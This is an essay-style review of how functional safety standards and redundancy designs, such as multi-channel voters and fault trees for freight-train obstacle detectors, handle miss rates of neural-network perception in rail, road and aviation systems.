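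But a developer gains little by establishing that the entry doesn't concern trained perception. The standard would then contain no method made for trained perception, and the ordinary software requirements for specification, review and testing would still apply. A network has trouble meeting those requirements. Braband and Schäbe avoid this problem only by moving the network's errors into the budget for random failures.

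The next edition deals with learned software more directly. The IEC lists a clarification of the scope regarding artificial intelligence among the significant changes since 2010. A 2025 draft of the general part, on the website of the British standards body BSI, divides the software into three technology classes. The standard applies to class I, and to class II only together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. A note adds that engineers can apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class, so an engineer could claim a SIL for the chip that runs a class III network without having one for the network.

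TR 5469, to which the draft refers, uses such classes to show how far a technology can comply with existing safety standards. According to its introduction, developers can show that a model is transparent and sufficiently complete if a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs, but will find compliance hard to demonstrate if there is no scientific model of the underlying behaviour. Compliance could be easy to demonstrate for a program that estimates a motor's temperature from its current, but it is hard for a pedestrian detector, because no theory predicts which pixels a person will produce.

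The report also grades the use of the technology by its final impact on the system, and combines class and use into a qualitative overview of relative risk. A network that helps developers sort test images would be graded differently from one that decides whether the track is clear, even if the two are technically identical.

This approach seems reasonable, but the requirements for class II are still in preparation. BSI says TS 22440 is meant to fill a gap in the general safety standards, which don't cover AI comprehensively and so make it hard for industries to adopt the technology. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside the applicable safety standards. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft whose comment period closed on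 11 April 2026.

The new edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is further along. Its software part reached the final-draft stage on 1 June 2026. The IEC has scheduled voting on part 7, which explains techniques, to close on 13 November 2026.

### Levels made for learned models

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the computer-safety conference SAFECOMP, proposes adapting the integrity levels to AI through a grade called AI-SIL. The analyst divides the function into conventional parts and parts that use AI, then judges how complex each AI part's inputs are and how far its outputs can be determined in advance. These judgements and the function's ordinary SIL give the AI-SIL, which sets how rigorous the development must be.

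The method accounts for how hard a network's inputs are to anticipate, which an ordinary SIL does not. A network that reads one temperature sensor and one that reads a camera may need the same SIL because their failures would be equally harmful, but developers have far less chance of anticipating everything the camera will see. A separate AI-SIL can require more work on the camera network, but it can't ensure that the work is effective. Two pedestrian detectors with the same inputs, outputs and SIL would receive the same AI-SIL even if one missed four times as many people as the other.

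In Germany, Putzer proposed in 2019 to give the network its own rate, which he called λ_AI after the usual symbol for a failure rate. Braband and Schäbe describe it as similar to a hazard rate but complain that it lacks a concise definition. This matters because a network's hourly rate depends on which errors count, how often the system encounters objects and in what conditions. Unless the definition settles these points, two engineers could give the same detector different values of λ_AI, and neither could use the result in a fault tree.

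Si and colleagues accept that current standards don't fit neural networks, and propose that future ones should set a minimum "functional reliability" for tasks such as pedestrian detection. Their measure combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real), recall (the share of real objects that are reported), and how much the network's box overlaps the true one. Testers would calculate it separately for different distance ranges. Si and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres, because a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 kilometres per hour and 29 metres from 50.

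Like Pai, they look for an improvement in repeated images. They take a detector with an average precision of 90.2 per cent, treat this as its chance of success in one image, and require a detection in at least two of three images. If the images are independent, the chance of success rises to

0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 = 0.973.

This example is weak even as an illustration. Average precision summarises how a detector performs over a range of thresholds, so it isn't the probability of finding a pedestrian at the threshold the car uses. Three successive images of the same person also aren't independent. A standard that set a minimum reliability would need a better way to calculate it, and would bring back the rate that supporters of development rigour wanted to avoid.

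### Road vehicles and aircraft

Industry standards have had to address errors that remain after careful development. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, as well as "output insufficiencies", which fall outside the traditional division into random and systematic failures.

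An output insufficiency is an answer that isn't good enough, although the system may contain no fault in the usual sense. The idea comes from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's equipment works as built but doesn't perform well enough, as when an intact network fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 26262, which defines the ASILs, covers malfunctions, such as a corrupted weight in the car's memory.

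ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and decided on 10 February 2026 to revise it.

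The planned replacement has several parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and a life cycle for AI safety. ISO registered both projects on 7 October 2026, so car makers will have to use the 2024 document for now.

Aviation began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why developers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE then began work on a new standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if that assessment requires a development assurance level above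 C.

Pai's warning system falls below this ceiling of level C because its failure effects are minor. The version of the runway sign detector that would help to steer an autonomous aircraft needs level B or A, which is above it. The committee's slides present the ceiling as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The ceiling is prudent, but it also suggests that the committee doesn't yet trust the new process as much as the established one for conventional software.

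The slides follow aviation practice in not giving software a failure probability. They describe a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", and they treat only hardware failures as random. This is in tension with their description of safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten can be correct only if its requirements permit one miss in ten. The committee can keep failure probabilities out of its account of software, but its requirements must then state an acceptable error rate.

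The document is also behind schedule. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 before publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts machine-learning applications into three levels by how much of a task the system takes over, from assisting a person through working as part of a team to advanced automation. These levels are different from integrity levels. The agency's guidance adds "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and the training. The agency also asks developers to connect performance metrics with the safety assessment, so it doesn't rely on process alone.

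### Concerns instead of numbers

Another group of researchers asks what could make a network fail instead of giving it a failure rate. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen "safety concerns", the sources of a network's weaknesses, and trace each one through the chain of causes in ISO 21448. For example, a network may never have seen a certain kind of stop sign in training. When the car meets one, the network fails to recognise it, and the car may drive through the junction. Nothing dangerous happens if the network confuses the new sign with another sign that also requires a stop.

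The concerns fall into four groups, depending on whether they come from the open world the car drives in, the data, the network or the evaluation methods. Developers of any automated-driving component face the open-world and evaluation concerns, while the data and network concerns are specific to deep learning. The grouping is also practical, since different teams in a company are responsible for the data, the network and the tests.

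Abrecht and colleagues have good reason to start with causes, because the same failure can need different remedies. A network can miss a stop sign because it has a misleading sticker on it, or because the sign is of an unfamiliar type. Training with manipulated images may help against stickers, and a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs may help with new signs. A miss rate combines both kinds of miss, so engineers can't use it to choose between these remedies.

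They also show why good average performance can be misleading. Ordinary training gives every example equal weight, whereas a safety engineer cares more about rare situations with severe consequences. Developers can give dangerous examples extra weight or include more of them, but they must first identify them. New ones also appear after training. When electric scooters arrived in cities, detectors that had never seen them would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians, who move much more slowly.

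However, a list of concerns can always grow, and it includes no rule for deciding when a remedy is good enough. If a developer adds 5,000 pictures of scooters, the concern about scooters shrinks, but the list doesn't show whether it has shrunk enough. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that some risk from unknown situations will remain. ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that this risk is acceptable and to keep monitoring it in the field, so they need some way to measure it.

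In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) go further by grading five limitations: poor generalization to new situations, heavy demands on computing power, decisions that people can't explain, physically implausible outputs (such as floating pedestrians), and a lack of robustness against disturbed or manipulated images. They assess each limitation separately as a source of accidents and as an opportunity for attackers.

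For accidents, Pavlitska and colleagues follow ISO 26262. The analyst rates how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and whether the driver could still prevent harm. These three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If the network responds too late because the car's computer is overloaded, they assume that the driver can't intervene in time. If the network reports an obstacle that isn't there, the driver may be able to regain control, so they give a milder rating.

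They assess the risk of an attack from its possible impact and feasibility. They rate poor generalization and lack of robustness as high risks, inexplicable decisions and implausible outputs as medium, and the demand for computing power as medium or low, depending on what the attacker targets.

These grades help developers decide what to work on first. But Pavlitska and colleagues assign them to neural networks in general, not to a particular detector. A detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in unfamiliar conditions would receive the same ASIL as one that misses 20 per cent, because both have imperfect generalization. The associated safety goal is to ensure "reliable detection" in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios. To show that a network had met this goal, a developer would have to decide how reliable detection must be.

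### Whether a level can cover a 4 per cent miss rate

Suppose two companies develop pedestrian detectors, follow the same process for the same integrity level, and keep equally good records. One detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and the other 4 per cent, perhaps because the second company uses a cheaper camera. Their records of specification, review and change control might not show the difference. An integrity level based on process alone therefore doesn't limit the miss rate.

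This matters less for conventional software, where few errors should remain. In a network, careful development removes mistakes such as wrong labels and faulty code, but the remaining misses mostly reflect what the network could learn from the data and what the camera could capture. Even excellent work may therefore leave a miss rate of four per cent.

A failure probability alone doesn't establish an integrity level either. A probability of 0.04 per demand lies within the SIL 1 band for rare demands, but SIL 1 has other requirements too. In a town where the detector encounters ten pedestrians an hour, it would miss 0.4 pedestrians per hour. If every miss counted as a dangerous failure, this rate would be 40,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1 under frequent demands.

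Supporters of development rigour can still reply, with good reason, that nobody should believe the 4 per cent without knowing how the company obtained it. If neighbouring frames from one video end up in both the training data and the test data, the network will do well on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on. Labelling errors can also distort the rate. Suppose labellers marked 1,000 pedestrians in the test images and the network found 960. If the labellers overlooked another 30 people in dark clothing, and the network missed those as well, it missed 70 of 1,030, or 6.8 per cent. An engineer who put 0.04 into a fault tree would be using much too low a figure, and more test images with the same labelling fault wouldn't correct it.

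Good records of how the company chose, separated and labelled its data could help an assessor find such mistakes. Rigorous development can therefore support a miss rate without replacing it. If Pai's network misses two images in ten when only one is permitted, better records won't make it acceptable. Aviation already uses both, with a development assurance level and a separate numerical objective.

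## The view that redundancy and monitoring should carry the claim

A company whose detector misses 4 per cent of pedestrians can also leave the network as it is and build a system around it that catches most of the misses. Some safety engineers prefer this approach. They accept a low-integrity network, meaning one whose development supports no integrity level or only an undemanding one, and base the safety claim on the system around it.

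The idea is older than neural networks. When aircraft began to use software, engineers adapted protective designs first used for hardware. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) finds several of these designs in the 1996 version of ARP 4754, a recommended practice for developing civil aircraft. They include dissimilar designs for the same function, an active unit with a monitor, and a main unit with a backup. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), a survey of automated driving, recommends similar methods: diverse redundancy, combining information from several sources, and monitoring during operation.

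### Two channels and a voter

The hypothetical train detector is a diverse two-channel design because its camera and radar observe the same scene using different technology. A computer called a voter merges their reports. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, which engineers call deciding to the safe side.

The voter can also use disagreement between channels to detect faults. Two channels may disagree briefly because one detects a distant object slightly earlier. If the disagreement lasts, one of them has probably failed, and the voter can raise a fault flag. With only one channel, a missed obstacle would not trigger this warning.

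Engineers use "N out of M" to describe voting rules in different ways. In the rail studies described below, N of the M channels must agree before the system accepts a result, so a design that needs both channels to report a clear track is "two out of two". Other engineers would call the same design "one out of two", because one channel is enough to stop the train.

### A monitor beside the network

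A monitor checks whether the system should use the network's answer. It applies a simpler test to the camera image the network received or to the answer itself. If either fails the test, the system discards the answer and does something safe, such as braking.

One simple test is whether successive images are identical, which suggests a frozen camera or thick fog. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also suggest checking the network's scores, because nearly equal scores for every type of object indicate an uncertain answer. They describe another method by Gruteser and colleagues, in which a conventional algorithm re-examines each box the network has drawn around an object. This can expose false alarms but does little against misses, because the network draws no box around a pedestrian it has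 overlooked.

A monitor helps only if the network's errors are concentrated in the cases the monitor rejects. Suppose a network misses 400 of 10,000 obstacles, and a monitor rejects its answer for 1,000 of them. If those 1,000 include 300 of the misses, 100 misses remain. If the misses are spread evenly, 360 remain. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports a favourable case, in which the network was more accurate on inputs that passed the checks. The checks reduced the system's calculated error probabilities, and the probability of aborting was very small.

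### Splitting a demanding level

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL between two elements if they are sufficiently independent and each can meet the safety requirement by itself. Developers can replace one element at ASIL D with two at ASIL B, or with one at C and one at A. They can also keep one element at D and develop the other without an ASIL. The split relaxes only the rigour of development, so the numerical target for random hardware failures still applies to the whole function.

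Keeping the conventional element at ASIL D avoids the need to quantify the network's errors, because the whole claim then rests on the conventional element. This split is useful mainly when the conventional element has an easier task than the network, since engineers who could build a conventional pedestrian detector to ASIL D would hardly need the network. For example, a radar that brakes for any large object close ahead doesn't have to recognise people, though it may also brake for an empty box.

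Peleska and colleagues split an autonomous train's controller in a similar way. One part drives the train, and may use AI to save energy. A protection part supervises the driving part and applies the brakes if the train exceeds its permitted speed or is about to pass the point where its permission to travel ends. The protection part needs SIL 4, while the driving part can have a lower SIL.

This split does not lower the integrity level required of the obstacle detector, because the protection part has no other way to detect obstacles such as fallen trees. Peleska and colleagues therefore assign the detector the highest level and require an additional evaluation of its AI. They also use redundant channels to make it reliable enough.

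### The freight-train obstacle detector

The most complete numerical example of a redundant design comes from Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They consider unstaffed freight trains running on ordinary open lines at up to 120 kilometres per hour. They exclude faster trains because they know of no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. The signalling system keeps other trains off the track, so the detector only has to find unexpected objects, such as people, fallen trees and cars on level crossings.

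The hazard is again a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. The tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that SIL 3 is enough because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train. A separate German project also treated SIL 3 as the strictest level necessary. But the figure has no official standing because the rail standards don't yet cover this kind of operation. Peleska and colleagues add that the figure may not suit trains carrying dangerous goods, which they would keep a driver on.

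The example assumes two demands a day, each either an obstacle or a period of degraded images. The permitted probability of failure per demand is then

10⁻⁷ ÷ (2/24) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

A channel that misses 4 per cent of obstacles exceeds this limit by a factor of 33,000. To meet the limit, a monitor would have to catch all but 3 in 100,000 of the channel's misses.

Gleirscher and colleagues instead put two channels into a module, one using conventional image processing and the other a trained network. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, with no link to the other. When the channels disagree, a voter chooses the safer result, so if both find an obstacle but at different distances, it reports the shorter distance.

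### The fault tree and the Markov model

In simplified form, the module's fault tree looks like this:

```
"No obstacle" reported, obstacle present             OR
 |-- voter mishandles a disagreement                AND
 |    |-- one channel fails
 |    |-- voter does not choose the safe side
 |-- both channels fail                              OR
 |    |-- both cameras fail unnoticed
 |    |-- both channels fail to recognise obstacle
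 |    |-- both links to the voter fail
 |-- voter fails although the channels agree
```

Gleirscher and colleagues require SIL 4 development for the ordinary software and hardware, and so assume that these contain no remaining systematic failures. The fault tree still has to cover random hardware faults and the obstacles that each channel systematically fails to recognise. Bad weather could obscure both cameras' views at once, but the designers expect at least one channel to detect fog or heavy snow in its images and raise a fault, which stops the train.

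A continuous-time Markov chain model of the module gives the probability of the top event. The model lists the states the module can be in and the rate of each move from one state to another. In every cycle, each channel takes an image, interprets it and sends its result to the voter.

For example, Peleska and colleagues give a network's speed as ten interpretations per second and its miss probability as 0.05. When an obstacle is present, the model then moves to "obstacle recognised" at a rate of 9.5 per second and to "obstacle missed" at 0.5 per second. The probability that it takes the wrong move is

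0.5 ÷ (9.5 + 0.5) = 0.05.

The speed cancels out, and timing has no influence on the result in this example.

A program called a model checker then finds the routes through the states that end in an unsafe result without a fault flag, and adds up their probabilities. Gleirscher and colleagues leave the two channels' miss probabilities as symbols, so the sum is a formula that engineers can fill in later with measured values.

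If each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04, the module misses it with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Gleirscher and colleagues observe that camera and voter faults play no significant role, so the detailed model gives the same answer as a single AND gate. This agreement is a useful check, but it also means that the result depends almost entirely on the two miss probabilities and on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for this assumption.

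Gleirscher and colleagues assumed the value of 0.04 after noting that published error probabilities for either type of channel are no lower than 0.02. Their results for other values are harder to follow. If both channels miss 10 per cent of obstacles, the product of their miss probabilities is 0.01, but the stated range for the module ends at 0.005. One possible reason is that some of the demands in the model are degraded images.

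### From one module to three

With two demands a day, the hazard rate of one module is

2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its inputs but would be roughly right for one demand a day. Peleska and colleagues corrected the figure in their report later that year. One module is far from sufficient at either rate, and the correct rate is about 1,300 times the limit.

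Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combine three modules, each with different training and different image-recognition software. A further voter accepts "no obstacle" only if all three modules agree, and otherwise the train brakes. The hazard rate becomes

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

or about one hazard in three billion hours. The slip in the single-module figure doesn't affect this result.

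The same arithmetic gives the hazard rates of other designs, if all channels are independent and each misses 4 per cent of obstacles.

| Design | Hazards per hour | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times |
| One module of two channels | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times |
| Three modules, any two can declare the track clear | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 times |
| Two modules, both must declare it clear | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | twice |
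| Three modules, all must declare it clear | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one 290th |

Redundancy makes the requirement on each network much easier to meet, but someone still has to show that each channel achieves the miss probability of 0.04 that every rate in the table assumes. Peleska and colleagues agree that designers should add a detection unit to a redundant system only after it has been assessed quantitatively.

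The figure for three modules also leaves out the final voter. Peleska and colleagues concede that adding modules does not reduce the voter's own unsafe faults, and they leave a redundant voter to future work. A voter that only just met SIL 4, which allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, would fail dangerously about 30 times as often as all three modules would miss the same obstacle. The system would still meet its limit of 10⁻⁷, but its hazard rate would be about 10⁻⁸ rather than 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

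### The redundancy rule in EN 50129

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronics in railway signalling, lets engineers claim credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. The restriction is sensible, because running a second copy of a program that contains a fault adds no protection against that fault.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this obstacle. They think engineers can neglect the remaining errors in ordinary software developed to SIL 4, but not the systematic misses of a trained network. They conclude that the current rail standards alone are not enough to certify the detector. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, which allows an analysis to include systematic failures caused by imperfect learning. Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on insufficient performance.

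This solution is incomplete because ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical requirements for integrity levels, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ still comes from rail practice. The calculation combines a rail target with a treatment of network errors that the rail standard doesn't provide for. An assessor might accept the combination, but neither standard establishes that 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is good enough for a detector of this kind.

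Gleirscher and colleagues also apply a rule from EN 50129 under which their system need not detect triple faults, because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If the standard's credit for redundancy covers only random hardware faults, it is doubtful that this rule covers three modules that all overlook the same obstacle.

### Rail projects since 2025

Recent projects provide few numbers for such designs. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe the safety argument for a driverless regional train in the German research project safe.trAIn. They list 22 concerns about AI, turn the relevant ones into requirements, and collect evidence for each. They don't calculate a hazard rate for the train. Experts have to set many of the thresholds by judgement because it may be impossible to determine how a particular concern affects the safety of the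 whole train.

The project also made limited progress on monitoring. Zeller and Schnitzer explain that the train needs a reliable way to recognise scenes unlike those in the network's training data, and that the project couldn't demonstrate one. It didn't address how to monitor the network's uncertainty during operation. Methods for noticing a gradual change in operating conditions exist, but the project had not yet applied them to the train. Monitors may still turn out to work well, but the project hasn't yet produced a catch rate that a designer could enter in a fault tree.

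*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (Kumar, Peelam and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a trackside system for Indian Railways that combines several signals. The system first confirms that something has entered the track, then uses a neural network to identify it as a person, a large animal or another obstruction. In a trial with 113 motion events, it detected intrusions with 95 per cent accuracy and no false alarms when it weighed the signals by probability. Methods based on simple yes-or-no decisions reached 85 per cent accuracy.

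These results are encouraging for a cheap warning system but much too weak to support an integrity level. If there were no false alarms, the errors were presumably misses, and even 1 miss in 20 is tens of thousands of times the rate that the freight-train example allows. The lack of false alarms isn't strong evidence either. A system with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of the 113 events would still have about a one in ten chance of raising none.

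### False stops

A voter that decides to the safe side lets any channel stop the train. Suppose each of the six channels in the freight-train design has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm during a journey, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059,

so about one journey in 17 includes a needless stop. A single channel would cause one in 100. This is the opposite of what happens with misses, where each additional channel makes the system safer.

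Peleska and colleagues would like to reduce these stops by letting any two of the three modules outvote the third. With the same false-alarm rate per channel, a needless stop would then occur on about one journey in 850. But two modules would also be enough to declare an occupied track clear, and at a miss probability of 0.04 the hazard rate would be six times the limit. The developers would first have to reduce each channel's miss probability to about 0.025. That is close to the best published value of 0.02, and lowering the detection threshold to reach it would cause more false alarms.

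If designers choose an older method for the conventional channel because it differs from a neural network, that channel may cause many of the false stops. According to *RailVQA* (2026), early methods that compared successive images or tracked movement between them often produced many false alarms in noisy surroundings.

Railway operators have reason to care about false alarms and delays, because a detector gives no protection if they don't install it or if they switch it off. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, includes minimal delay to trains and road traffic among the requirements for an ideal detector. Kumar and colleagues report that India has installed an existing optical-fibre intrusion detector in only 20 of its 101 elephant corridors because of its high cost and frequent false alarms.

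### Trains, cars and aircraft

A false stop on a railway usually isn't dangerous, because the train can't leave its track and the signalling system keeps following trains at a distance. Peleska and colleagues therefore treat false alarms as a problem for availability, not safety. They also give the train milder responses than an emergency stop. It can slow down while an obstacle is still far away, continue at reduced speed, or hand over to a remote operator. If none of these works, a driver can board the train and take control.

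A car has no such protected space, and another vehicle may hit it from behind if it brakes for a shadow. Reporting an obstacle is therefore not always safe, and the safer choice may depend on the traffic behind. The designer might prefer a majority vote, so that one mistaken channel can't make the car brake.

Majority voting gives up much of the benefit of redundancy. With three independent channels that each miss 4 per cent of pedestrians, a voter that brakes for any detection misses 0.04³, or about 6 in 100,000. A majority voter misses a pedestrian whenever two or more channels do, with a probability of

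3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ = 0.0047,

or about 470 in 100,000. That is 73 times as many misses from the same three channels.

The freight train only has to stop after a fault, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. If its perception component fails during an approach, the pilots can usually climb away and try again, but the aircraft must land eventually. An aircraft without pilots would need some part of the system to keep working after a fault.

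Peleska and colleagues expect to transfer their results to automatic taxiing, take-off and landing, but the voting rule will probably need changes. A taxiing aircraft can normally brake for a false alarm, much as a train does. During take-off, however, an aircraft eventually is moving too fast to stop before the end of the runway. If one channel then reports an obstacle that isn't there, braking may cause an accident.

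## From a perception error to a hazard

The freight-train calculation counts it as a hazard whenever every channel misses an obstacle, which is reasonable for a train that has to stop for anything on its track. Many of the errors a car's detector makes, however, do no harm. If it misses a parked van 150 metres away for a tenth of a second, it will probably detect the van in the next image, before the car has to react. To put a miss rate into a fault tree, an engineer therefore has to know how many of the misses can lead to a hazard.

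### Harmless and dangerous misses

Recall gives every labelled object the same weight. Suppose two detectors each miss 400 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a set of test images. The first misses 398 far away and 2 within braking distance, while the second misses 300 far away and 100 within braking distance. Both have a recall of 96 per cent, but the second makes fifty times as many dangerous errors.

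It isn't clear which distant objects a detector should find. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that the performance of radar and similar sensors usually fades gradually with distance and angle. If testers compare a detector with a second sensor system, each may pick up a distant object that the other doesn't, even though both work perfectly at closer range. Testers can set a sharp border beyond which missed objects don't count, but moving it outwards by 20 metres may raise the miss rate of the same detector.

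*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) describes one hazardous case for an automated car as failing to identify an unobstructed pedestrian within a certain distance. It suggests calling a detection safe if the network's box contains the entire box a person drew around the pedestrian. Ordinary measures are based on how much the two boxes overlap, so a box that cuts off an outstretched arm can still score well. However, a box around the whole image would always pass the stricter rule.

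Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, try to connect a detector's errors to crashes. They cite an earlier safety-case template with two sample claims, that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector recognises traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the recognition rate affects the crash rate.

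To fill this gap, they define hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Missing an approaching car in one image may not matter, but missing it in several could make the automated car pull out in front of it. The probability of a crash of this kind is

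P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

Suppose a car makes two such turns an hour, its detector produces the dangerous pattern in one turn out of 100,000, and half of these cases end in a crash. The crash rate is then 2 × 0.00001 × 0.5, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Only the middle factor is a measure of the detector's performance. The first depends mainly on the roads, and the last on how the car and other drivers react. If engineers don't know the last factor, they can set it to 1, as Salay and colleagues do in their case study.

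Developers can then test the detector on images from the left-turn situation and count only the errors that belong to the pattern. To extend the result from single images to sequences, they also need to know whether an error is more likely after another error, as it may be when an oncoming car has a reflective surface.

This method works only if the engineers have thought of all the important situations. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the other 0.6 per cent to estimate what the list leaves out. They acknowledge that this assumes human crash data also apply to automated cars. The assumption is doubtful because a detector may miss things that hardly any driver would, such as a person in an unusual costume.

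### A model of road hazards

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), from City, University of London and Intel, start from the traffic instead in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. They model dangerous situations on the road and failures of the car as random processes. In the basic version of their model, a severe accident requires a dangerous situation and a failure at the same time. They describe a failure rate that varies with road conditions, but they hold every rate constant in their calculations and leave the variation to later work.

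The modelled car is always in one of six states: normal traffic, a hazard it has recognised, a hazard it has recognised late, a hazard it has overlooked, a reaction to a hazard that doesn't exist, or an accident, which ends the calculation.

The hazard data come from drone recordings of German motorways. Popov and colleagues selected vehicles travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour and counted a hazard whenever a collision could have been less than five seconds away, under pessimistic assumptions about braking and acceleration. They found more than 16,000 hazards. On average, a hazard lasted 4.2 seconds and the next began 18 seconds after it ended, or about 160 hazards an hour.

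When the car overlooks a hazard, the model gives three possible outcomes. In one case out of 100,000, an accident follows directly. In 99 per cent of cases the car recognises the hazard late, and one in 10,000 of those late recognitions ends in an accident. The remaining hazards simply go away. Altogether, about 1.1 in 10,000 overlooked hazards lead to an accident. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the accident rate is

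160 × 0.0001 × 0.00011 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The limit is one severe accident in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), which Popov and colleagues take as the rate for a human driver. The same calculation gives the following results for other miss probabilities.

| Probability of overlooking a hazard | Average time between overlooked hazards | Accident rate compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 62 hours | one sixth |
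| 0.0005 | 12 hours | just below |
| 0.001 | 6 hours | almost twice |
| 0.01 | 37 minutes | 18 times |

Popov and colleagues conclude that perception must be very reliable, but that its failure rate can be higher than the permitted accident rate. In the second row, the car overlooks a hazard about every 12 hours and still has less than one accident in 100,000 hours. They attribute this to non-hazardous traffic masking the failures.

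The gap in these figures comes from the assumption that only about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 ends in an accident. Normal traffic masks many detection errors, but that can't explain the gap, because the figures already exclude errors made outside hazards. Popov and colleagues give no data for the assumption, though it may well be realistic, since human drivers in the recordings went through 160 of these hazards an hour. If the true figure were one in 900, the tolerable miss probability would be ten times lower.

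They also calculate the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. It is almost 2 per cent for a miss probability of 0.0001 and 8 per cent for 0.0005. For 0.001 they give more than 30 per cent, about twice what the parameters used for the other two results would produce.

Varying the average time for which a hazard stays overlooked from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds hardly changed the accident probability in their model. This finding is less informative than it looks, because the model applies a fixed accident probability when that time ends, however long it lasted. The difference could matter on a real motorway, where a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels 27 metres in 0.8 seconds and 107 metres in 3.2 seconds.

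Popov and colleagues at first assume that the car handles every recognised hazard perfectly. If one recognised hazard in a million ended in an accident, the rate would be 160 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 16 times the limit, and they put the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours above 80 per cent. Recognised hazards are so much more common than overlooked ones that even rare failures to respond correctly can cause more accidents than all the misses. In that case, a company would gain little from a better detector. False alarms had almost no effect, though Popov and colleagues set the chance of each one causing an accident at no more than one in 100,000.

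The last row of the table comes closest to existing detectors. Popov and colleagues cite accuracies of 80 to 99 per cent per object. Even at 99 per cent, the car would far exceed the limit if every missed object meant an overlooked hazard. Some missed objects would be harmless, but nobody can tell how many from the accuracy alone.

### Following an aircraft along a taxiway

A steering system works in a closed loop because the network's output moves the vehicle, and the movement changes the next image. To analyse such a system, engineers can replace the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities and combine it with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this method to a car near a pedestrian on the pavement.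 It calculates how the probability that the car meets its safety requirements changes with the detector's precision and recall.

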